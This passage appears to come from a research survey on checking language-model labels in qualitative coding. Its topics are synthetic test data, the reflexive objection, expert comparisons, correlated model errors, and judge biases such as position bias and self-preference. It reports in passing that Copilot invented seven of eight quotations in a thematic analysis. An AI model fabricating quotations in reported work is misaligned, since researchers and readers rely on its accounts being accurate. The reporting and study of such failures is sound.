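Anthropic tested Clio, its system for grouping conversations with its Claude models by topic, on conversations whose topics were already known (*Clio*, 2024). People chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude split these into narrower topics and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of these conversations in the right category, and 84% of those in a second set about 18 harmful topics.

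Clio scored 94% when it was given the 20 correct categories, so the figure doesn't measure how well it discovers categories. It summarised the conversations and formed small groups without help, but then only had to assign each group to one of the 20. In a separate run, Clio also had to invent the broad categories. Anthropic judged the results of this run by eye and gives no accuracy figure. Most of the results were sensible, and Clio put most of the software questions into a category about software development. But it put many questions about geopolitics into a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

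More recent tests give the system less help. A 2025 survey, *From Reasoning to Learning*, describes work by Movva and colleagues in which a model proposed features that distinguish two collections of texts. The researchers scored the proposals by how well they matched and covered the known features. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) hides causes in artificial datasets and asks a system to find them among decoys, which are correlated with the real causes but have no direct effect on the outcome. That study uses tables of data, not codes for texts, but decoys would be just as useful in a test of inductive coding. For instance, every unhappy employee in a set of synthetic interviews could mention their commute, to test whether a model mistakes the commute for the reason they are unhappy.

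#### When a model also wrote the texts

A high score on synthetic texts may not carry over to real ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write new versions of two reading tests created by people. The new questions were often valid but easier for language models than the originals. In *ABCD-LINK* (2025), model-written news articles and peer reviews resembled real ones in most aspects of style but were less specific. A text written to illustrate one category probably makes that category unusually obvious, while a real interview may touch on five topics and never state the most important one.

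The texts may not contain what the researchers meant to plant. Anthropic suspects that accuracy was lower on harmful topics partly because Claude wrote those conversations evasively. As with rebuilding a text from its label, a model that both writes the texts and labels them can make the same mistake in each task.

Using real texts of known origin would remove some of these problems, but the answer key would still contain only the categories that the researchers thought of. People usually code inductively because they hope to find something they didn't expect. A system could recover every planted category and still miss the unexpected ones in a real collection.

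### The reflexive objection

All these methods assume that a test can show that some codes are better than others. Many qualitative researchers reject this assumption. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers examine how their own background and theoretical commitments shape what they see in the texts. In a 2023 passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke describe the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate".

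On this view, a code is one researcher's reading. A researcher who has often been the only woman on a software team might hear exhaustion in the engineer's remark that diversity efforts are "invisible to me", while a colleague might hear indifference. If they discussed it and agreed on one label, that label wouldn't be any more accurate, because there was no accurate label to find. For the same reason, a model's confidence, its consistency over repeated runs, or a comparison with human codes couldn't show that its labels were accurate. Researchers should instead explain to readers how they arrived at their interpretation.

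In late 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries applied this reasoning to AI in an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). They argue that reflexive analysis requires a subjective researcher who occupies a particular position in the world, so generative AI doesn't fit the method, whatever the quality of its output. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, they give three reasons: AI can't make meaning, people should do qualitative research themselves, and AI does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for it.

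The objection is strongest when the interpretation itself is the result. It is weaker against a report that 40% of interviewees mentioned a lack of support, because other people can check a claim about how often something occurs.

#### Replies to the letter

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, wants to replace the question of whether a machine can make meaning with the empirical question of whether its analysis is close enough to a human analyst's. Jowsey and colleagues had tested Microsoft's Copilot on five published datasets and concluded that it couldn't do thematic analysis. On interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot found eight themes for the parents and none for the professionals who worked with them. It invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

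De Paoli argues that Copilot was bound to fail the test because it had to process all the interviews and carry out every stage of the analysis from a single prompt. He gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated the stages. The model produced eight themes for the parents and six for the professionals, and 20 of the passages it picked out were also quoted in the original study.

This is good evidence that the Copilot result came largely from how the researchers used Copilot, but weaker evidence that the new analysis was good. De Paoli matched the themes to the original ones himself, mostly by their names. Two of the original themes had no match until he ran a further analysis, in which he asked for about as many sub-themes as the original study had. The reply also can't settle the argument with reflexive researchers, who don't accept similarity to another analyst's themes as a measure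 of quality.

*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) has the same difficulty. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, cites a study of classroom discussions in which AI agreed with experts 96% of the time. One reader replied that judging thematic analysis by agreement between coders misunderstands the reflexive kind. Goh's better argument uses a case where the AI and the experts disagreed. The experts had dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote that the AI counted as evidence for an argument. The mismatch made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning, and a model's label can prompt such rethinking even if it is wrong.

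Academic replies in 2026 mostly object to a complete ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that a ban could stop qualitative methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI is a varied set of models rather than a single method, and that researchers can configure many of these models themselves.

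Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's main concerns but thinks the important distinction is between analysis led by AI and analysis led by people. If a researcher reads every interview and treats the model's codes as suggestions, the interpretation remains the researcher's, and nobody needs to validate the model's codes separately. This argument doesn't apply when a model codes thousands of texts that no person will read.

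## Whether human coders who agree are right

Agreement between coders is strong evidence that they are right if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question about a text and are each wrong 20% of the time, at random. All three then give the same answer on 52% of texts, and only 1.5% of those unanimous answers are wrong. If they also share a habit that makes all three misread one text in ten, they agree slightly more often, on 57% of texts, but 19% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and nobody could tell this from the labels alone.

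Evidence about shared mistakes therefore has to come from outside the group of coders. Researchers can bring in an independent judge or, more rarely, find out the truth about what the text describes.

### A blind comparison of people and models

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, a study in which three trained coders and five language models labelled 2,560 messages that school educators had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes for what an educator wanted, such as help with grading or planning a unit, and each message could have several codes or none. The coders had practised together for three rounds and written down how to handle borderline cases. They also wrote the definitions that the models received.

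On the roughly 285 messages that all three people coded, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. A researcher who used the human codes as the standard would have concluded that the models were much worse than the people.

The judge was an education researcher with school teaching experience who had taken no part in the coding. For each comparison, the judge saw a message and two sets of codes in random order, without knowing where either came from, and could prefer one set, accept both or reject both. Of the 855 comparisons, 555 were between a person's codes and a model's. The judge preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

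The coders' practice rounds help explain why overlap and preference gave different results. Coders who have agreed on how to handle a borderline case will code similar cases the same way afterwards, whether or not an outsider likes their solution.

An expert who chose at random would also have produced an even split, but the results for individual models make that unlikely:

| Model | Clear choices between model and person | Expert preferred the model |
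|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 102 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 37.3% |

The near tie is therefore an average over models of very different quality. Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models' share would have been 55%.

#### Ranking the coders

Liu and colleagues ranked the three people and five models with a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. Each coder *i* gets a score *s*_i, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that the expert prefers one coder's work:

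P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The statistical model finds the scores that best fit all 801 clear choices, including those between two human coders or two language models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 0.351, the best human coder scored 0.288, and GPT-4o scored lowest at −0.524. These scores imply that the expert would prefer Claude Opus 4.8 to the best human coder 52% of the time and to GPT-4o 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked above two of the three human coders.

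The expert may have preferred longer lists of codes, which could explain part of this ranking. The three leading models averaged between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people. GPT-4o gave no code to 41% of messages, while people left only 2% uncoded. But for particular codes, the expert often rejected the models' additions, so length can't explain the whole ranking. Comparing only lists of equal length would show how much length mattered.

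A blind comparison can also show only which of two code sets an expert prefers, not how many of the codes in either set are wrong.

### Whether the expert overruled a consensus

Liu and colleagues compared people and models on individual codes by looking at cases where only one of the two sets contained a given code. They counted the code as endorsed if the expert preferred the set that contained it.

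The expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses of the code ELA (English language arts) Skills Development, but only 30% of the human coders' uses. The human coders had agreed with each other fairly well on this code, with a Jaccard score of 0.48, and Liu and colleagues conclude that they shared a reading that was too narrow. For Tiered Scaffolding, which involves giving pupils different levels of support, the expert instead endorsed 86% of the human coders' uses and 27% of the models'. Educators often imply this purpose without stating it, and the models applied the code too freely.

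The ELA result is weaker evidence against human consensus than it seems. A Jaccard score of 0.48 means that when at least one of two people used the code, both used it slightly less than half the time. The expert also compared one person's codes with one model's, so the other two people might not have given a code that the expert rejected. And because the expert chose between whole sets of codes, a different code may have decided the choice.

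A narrow reading of the codes doesn't fully explain the numbers either. Coders who reserve a code for clear cases will miss some cases where it applies, but they should usually be right when they use it. The expert rejected 70% of the human coders' contested uses. The coders may have drawn the boundary in a different place, or the contested uses may have been unusual cases that there was good reason for the models to leave out. If the expert worked from the written definitions without the coders' notes on borderline cases, the disagreement may also have been about a convention missing from the codebook.

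The counts are also small, with a median of only 18 contested comparisons per code. At that size, a gap like the one for ELA could be three out of ten against five out of eight, which chance could easily produce. Liu and colleagues call the individual percentages indicative, but they still sort codes into groups, including 12 on which they would prefer a model and 15 they say require a person. Some codes would land in the wrong group by chance, so the groups need testing on new messages.

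They also argue that agreement between people and models can hide shared errors, because the expert rarely endorsed either side's use of some codes. But endorsement rates cover only cases where one side used the code and the other did not, so these rates can't reveal a mistake that both sides made.

#### Checking unanimous labels directly

A more direct test is to have an expert relabel texts without seeing the original labels, then check whether the expert agrees with the original coders where they were unanimous. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did this with TikTok comments that crowd workers had labelled for hostility to immigrants. The expert relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 106 (88.3%). Of the 14 comments on which they disagreed, the crowd had been divided on 11 and unanimous on only three.

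This is good evidence for trusting unanimous coders on a fairly concrete question. The expert agreed less often with one of the models tested, on 91 of the 120 comments. Some of the model's errors came from treating a vague comment as being about immigrants when nothing in the text indicated that. The finding about coders may not extend to codes that depend on an educator's unstated purpose. An expert who shares the coders' assumptions would also miss any mistakes that follow from them.

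*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The task was to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that a source text does not support. Two models agreed with each other but contradicted the human label on about 9% of examples. Two people re-judged up to 100 of these conflicts in each of two datasets, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels.

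The models' accuracy could hardly have fallen, because the old labels counted both models as wrong on all these conflicts, so any change to a yes-or-no label had to favour them. The people did not re-judge examples where the models agreed with the old label, so they could not find errors shared by both. Zhao and Liu's audit of disputed codes has the same limitation. Such audits can show that some human labels are wrong, but a fair comparison of error rates also requires re-judging a random sample of undisputed labels.

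### Confidence scored against a disputed standard

The models in the study by Liu and colleagues also stated how confident they were in each code. When confidence was at least 0.9, people had given the same code 66% of the time, compared with 29% when it was below 0.7. But the relationship differed greatly between models:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement with people rose steadily from 17% in the lowest range of confidence to 83% in the highest.
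- GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 37 and 43 percentage points between low and high confidence, although Haiku's agreement did not rise steadily.
- GPT-4o's agreement rose from 27% to 64%, but it never stated a confidence above 0.9. A rule that sent everything below 0.9 to a person would have sent all its codes.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash stated at least 0.7 for more than 91% of its codes, and its agreement hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9.

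These figures measure how well confidence predicts agreement with the human coders, the standard that Liu and colleagues question. If a model confidently used a code the coders had overlooked, its confidence was counted as misplaced, even if the expert would have endorsed the code. High confidence may therefore mark easy codes that everyone reads alike and be a poor guide to who is right on harder ones. The expert's choices offer a better test, because the researchers could check whether the models were more confident in the codes the expert endorsed.

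Agreement among the models raises the same problem. When only one of the five models gave a message a certain code, human coders had also given the message that code 12% of the time. The share rose with each additional model that agreed, reaching 31% for three models and 63% for all five.

People confirmed 63% of the codes that five models gave unanimously, but they did not always endorse each other's codes either. If two people give equally many codes, a Jaccard score of 0.52 means that each gives about two thirds of the other's codes (2 × 0.52 / 1.52, or 68%). A person was therefore almost as likely to confirm a code from five unanimous models as one from another trained coder, so the 63% does not by itself show that unanimous models are wrong more than a third of the time.

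People also assigned codes that no model gave, and these made up 32% of the human codes. Liu and colleagues suggest that these codes required human expertise. Some probably did, but others may have been human mistakes, and agreement figures can't separate the two.

### Why one expert is not enough

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have preferred the human coders' readings. They therefore present their results as evidence that agreement and quality can diverge, without claiming that human coding is systematically wrong.

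A second or third expert could change the human labels considerably, as a study of cognitive distortions shows. These are habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) took 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels differed from the human ones and showed both sets of labels to three psychology experts, without saying which was which. Each expert divided their preferences almost evenly between the human labels and the model's.

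Those totals resemble the even split in the study of educators' messages, but the three experts often chose different labels for the same text, and their kappa was only 0.20. One rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the other two rejected both in 5% and 9%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the check could neither prove nor disprove that either set of labels was valid. They note that many of the texts describe events without including the writer's thoughts about them, and that a therapist would normally ask further questions before naming a distortion.

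The choice of a single expert can also determine which side appears to win. If Martinez Montes and colleagues had asked only the first of their four experts, they would have reported an 87% preference for the model, compared with 42% if they had asked only the third. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree with people more often on texts that also divide people, so experts are likely to differ in this way on the texts that a verifier has to settle.

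A panel of experts would make the ELA result much easier to interpret. If several experts independently rejected the coders' uses of that code, that would be strong evidence that the coders had misread it. If the experts disagreed with each other, the code's definition would more likely be at fault, and the overall tie between people and models might mean only that the codebook permits both readings. A second expert could first judge a random 150 of the 855 comparisons, which would give an estimate of the two experts' agreement with a standard error of about four percentage points.

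The panel would also need to see messages on which all three coders agreed. Otherwise, it would again be judging individual coders, not their consensus. Even then, experts with similar training may share an assumption, which is why the few studies with an independent answer to check against are valuable.

### When the outcome is known

Speed dating provides one such answer, because afterwards each pair either exchanges contact details or doesn't. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) used 964 four-minute dates between students, 23% of which led to an exchange. GPT-4 read the transcripts and rated how likely each pair was to match. Four people rated 500 of the same transcripts, and another 18 people watched videos of the dates.

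| Comparison of match ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the real outcome | 0.12 |
| Transcript readers and the real outcome | 0.13 |
| Video raters and the real outcome | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 and transcript readers | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 and video raters | 0.31 |
| Transcript readers and video raters | 0.45 |

GPT-4 and the people who read transcripts agreed with each other far more than either matched the outcome. A researcher who had only their ratings could have taken the correlation of 0.34 between them as a sign that both had detected attraction. The pattern doesn't hold between GPT-4 and the video raters, who predicted the outcome as well as they agreed with GPT-4. But the video raters and the transcript readers agreed with each other more than either group matched the outcome, so the pattern can also occur between two groups of people.

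Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the raters misread the dates. Raters who read the same transcript may agree with each other and still predict the outcome poorly, because transcripts leave out looks, gestures and tone of voice. Even the daters' own ratings, given right after each date, had a correlation of only 0.50 with the outcome.

The cues that the raters seem to have used are better evidence of a shared mistake. Matz and colleagues measured 117 language features in each transcript. Positive tone correlated at 0.28 with GPT-4's ratings and 0.19 with the human ratings, but only 0.05 with real matches. Both GPT-4 and the people apparently overestimated how often cheerful conversations led to a match. Neither set of ratings reflected that pairs who talked about money were less likely to match.

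As another example, *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* says that both people and GPT-4 took negative words such as "no" and "never" as signs of rejection. In the original data, this is much truer of GPT-4 (−0.29) than of people (−0.06). These words correlated slightly positively with real matches (0.09), but with 117 features, a few correlations of that size could arise by chance.

The choice of outside standard also matters. GPT-4 and the transcript readers predicted equally well whether a pair would exchange details, but the transcript readers did about twice as well (0.27 against 0.13) at predicting how likely the daters had said they were to choose each other. Whether the transcript readers are better judges of attraction than GPT-4 therefore depends on whether attraction means what people feel or what they do.

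#### Asking the author

Researchers can sometimes check labels about a writer's feelings or intentions by asking the writer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions expressed in each of their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the posts from the same list of 27 emotions plus "neutral".

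Three of the human readers for each post matched its author in age group, gender and race. When most of these readers chose the same emotion, the author had also chosen it only 38% of the time, averaged over the categories. The figure was also 38% when most of the models chose the same emotion. However, the models identified 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, compared with 29% for these readers, so the models' F1 score was higher (0.40 against 0.32).

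Some of the gap may come from the people who wrote the posts. Li and colleagues suspect that a few labelled their posts carelessly, and some marked a post "neutral" despite its emotional language. Other posts contained few clues to their writers' emotions. In one, the writer introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

The readers' label may still be right for a study of how posts come across to an audience, but in a study of what people feel it is a poor substitute for the author's own answer, however well the readers agree. The codes for educators' messages are partly about intentions, so asking some of the educators what they intended would test both the coders' consensus and the expert's objections to it.

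## Whether a model's checks repeat the errors of its labels

Few researchers can ask the people who wrote their texts what they meant. Researchers more often check a model's labels against further model output, such as repeated runs, a critique or the votes of other models. Such a check adds evidence only if it can reject a wrong label. If a model labels a sarcastic compliment as sincere and the critique repeats the misreading, the critique will confirm the wrong label. A wrong label can also pass when the same model assigns it and then rebuilds the text from it.

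### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians who correct estimates without human labels work out each labeller's accuracy from how often pairs of labellers agree, assuming independent mistakes. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

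If every pair of annotators agrees on 82% of texts, their accuracy *p* is 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An accuracy of 10% would produce the same agreement, so the researcher also has to assume that the annotators are right more often than not.

Three annotators are enough even if they differ in skill. Let b = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two annotators *i* and *j*,

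2 × agreement_ij − 1 = b_i × b_j

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of texts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, b² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so b is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. With only two annotators, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, which estimates the true labels together with a table of each annotator's errors (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). A program starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each annotator departs from it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Later versions also allow for the difficulty of each text, but according to *Dependence-Aware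 Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), they typically still assume that annotators' votes are independent once the true label and features such as difficulty are fixed.

A shared habit breaks this assumption. Suppose the three annotators are each right 90% of the time on four fifths of the texts, as before. On the remaining fifth, they all lean towards the same wrong reading and choose it 90% of the time. Any two of them still agree on 82% of the texts in both groups, so the calculation again puts their accuracy at 90%. Their true accuracy is

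0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If yes and no are equally common among the true labels in both groups, every pattern of votes is exactly as frequent as it would be if the mistakes were independent, so no analysis of the votes alone could detect the shared bias.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* statistically models how the annotators' votes depend on each other instead of assuming they are independent. This can help when some annotators resemble each other more than the rest do, but it can't reveal a bias that all of them share unless the researcher has other information.

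### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer were more likely to make the same errors. More accurate models were too, even when they came from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

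Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. A researcher who scores a cheap model's labels against a stronger model's labels can expect the same kind of overestimate.

Questions with factual answers may be a poor guide to interpretive labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task that depends more on reading: whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

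effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such pair. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if mistakes were independent. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on the other pairs, 37% of which were wrong.

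Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's accuracy without an answer key, on these votes. It chose the right label 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On two similar datasets it was 0.1 points worse and 0.8 points better than majority vote, so the method gave almost no improvement when the annotators were language models.

Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. However, even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

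Mistakes in the human labels can also inflate the correlation between models' errors, because every model that reads a mislabeled text correctly is counted as wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by reversing up to 10% of their reference labels at random. The average correlation among ten small judges (models that evaluate texts) rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Systematic errors in the human labels could have a larger effect.

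#### Newer and more accurate models

Hossain and colleagues also asked leading models from three developers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a dataset about the safety of answers, they were right only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60.

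Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is less likely to catch the ones that remain. The table shows the effect of correlated errors on a yes-or-no label when the labeller and the checker are each wrong on 20% of texts. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the fraction of texts on which both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong labels that the checker repeats | Error rate where the two agree |
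|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 9.7% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 12.9% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 15.6% |

When the checker's errors correlate with the labeller's at 0.4, close to Kohli's average, the checker repeats about half of the labeller's mistakes. Keeping only the labels on which the two agree still lowers the error rate from 20% to 13%, but a researcher who assumed their errors were independent would expect 6%.

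#### Whether people are more independent

People also share mistakes, though perhaps fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same three datasets. Kohli drew the labels at random from the 100 available for each pair, so the estimate describes strangers working alone. A trained team that has discussed borderline cases may be less independent.

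*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger gap between models and people in forecasts of real events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too, so it doesn't explain why the models' errors were more correlated.

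### What a mixed panel gains

A panel of model judges can be useful even if its members share many errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed each judge alone. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

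Kohli's results are less encouraging. Models from the same developer made errors that were only slightly more similar (by about 0.05) than those of models from different developers, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. The panel matched the best single model on one dataset and did worse by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

That comparison is a little unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best model without human labels. On the main dataset, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Using the vote would therefore give a researcher 4.5 points more accuracy than choosing a model at random, and would avoid the risk of choosing the worst one.

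Hossain and colleagues mixed models more deliberately, adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones. This raised the panel's worth from 1.9 votes to 3.8 on RewardBench and from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety data. The mixed panel was the most accurate on the safety data, where it was right 71.3% of the time, but on RewardBench it reached 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. These results only partly support the statement in the paper's introduction that the mixed panel was also the most accurate.

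The number of effective votes overstates the benefit of adding weak models. If a strong model is wrong 11% of the time and a weak one 34% of the time, the correlation between their errors would be only about 0.5 even if the weak model repeated every mistake the strong one made. Some of their apparent independence therefore comes from the weak model's additional mistakes.

An average correlation can also hide a group of models that fail together. When Hossain and colleagues removed one such group from the ten small judges, the majority became right on 104 of the 319 RewardBench pairs it had got wrong. But they needed the right answers to know that removing the group helped. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their tests, to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using such a sample to calibrate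 the whole panel usually works better than using it to pick the most accurate judges.

Treating each vote as independent can also make significance tests misleading. If ten models label 100 texts, the researcher still has evidence about only 100 texts. In one set of simulated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each text once.

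### High repeatability can hide a bias

Running one model several times is cheaper than assembling a panel, but the runs share even more errors than the panel's members do. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models vote repeatedly on pairs of answers designed to mislead them. The correlation between errors in different runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Even at a correlation of 0.7, five runs are equivalent to only 1.3 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Even independent votes would not have helped a model that is wrong more often than right, so the correlations are better evidence of shared errors than these accuracy figures.

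A model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions. Each test consisted of 50 answers from one model to the same question. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its tests on science questions, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

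More consistent answers were more often right in every comparison that Ding made. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and were lowest for GPT-4.1 and the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, on science questions. In an exploratory check, two smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain, so adding another developer's model would not have exposed all of these mistakes.

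#### The test of 21 judges

A repeatability test can also miss an obvious fault. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments in which 21 models chose the better of two answers, presented in both orders. A judge unaffected by position would choose the first answer half the time, so they measured position bias by how far its actual rate was from half.

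Among the 16 judges also tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Its position bias was 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias. They were the only two of the 21 judges with a position bias above 0.10, but a researcher who checked only repeatability would have approved both.

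Norman and colleagues' claim that high repeatability often masks severe bias is too strong, because only 2 of the 16 judges showed both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 0.977 for repeatability and only 0.038 for position bias. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes high repeatability almost automatic, and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results. The study does establish that repeatability and bias are separate properties.

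Position bias is easy to find without human labels, because the order of the answers should make no difference. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on one dataset and 17% on a harder one. Someone labelling speeches could reverse the order of the categories in the prompt. This is a better check than another identical run, since it changes something that may have caused the error. But it can't find a misreading unrelated to order. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels, the correlation between models' errors hardly changed, going from 0.391 to 0.399.

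#### Reliability scores that describe the texts

Some statistics that seem to measure a model's reliability mostly reflect the texts it labelled. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. KR-20, a statistic from educational testing, measures how consistently a test's items separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks.

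The model's KR-20 score of 0.52 does not show that it marked poorly, because an error-free marker would have received the same score. In simulations with the model's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing the model's marks with the correct ones revealed a clear bias that KR-20 did not show. The model accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

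### Whether models favour their own work

A model may also favour a label because it produced that label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models preferred their own summaries to those of other models. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. This suggests that researchers without reference labels should give less weight to a model's approval of its own work than to another model's approval.

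But a model's preference for its own work is reasonable if that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using maths, programming and factual questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the analysis covered pairs where exactly one answer was right. On maths questions, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

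Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong they tended to prefer their own answers more. They did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues also found that models that answered questions well were generally better at judging other answers, which is a reason to use the strongest available model as a critic.

These results depend on knowing which answers are right. If a model reviews 1,000 labels for moral rhetoric and keeps 950, the count doesn't show whether most of those labels are right or the model has failed to correct its mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to subjective tasks because the causes lie in the models, but they did not test this.

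#### Favouritism or inability

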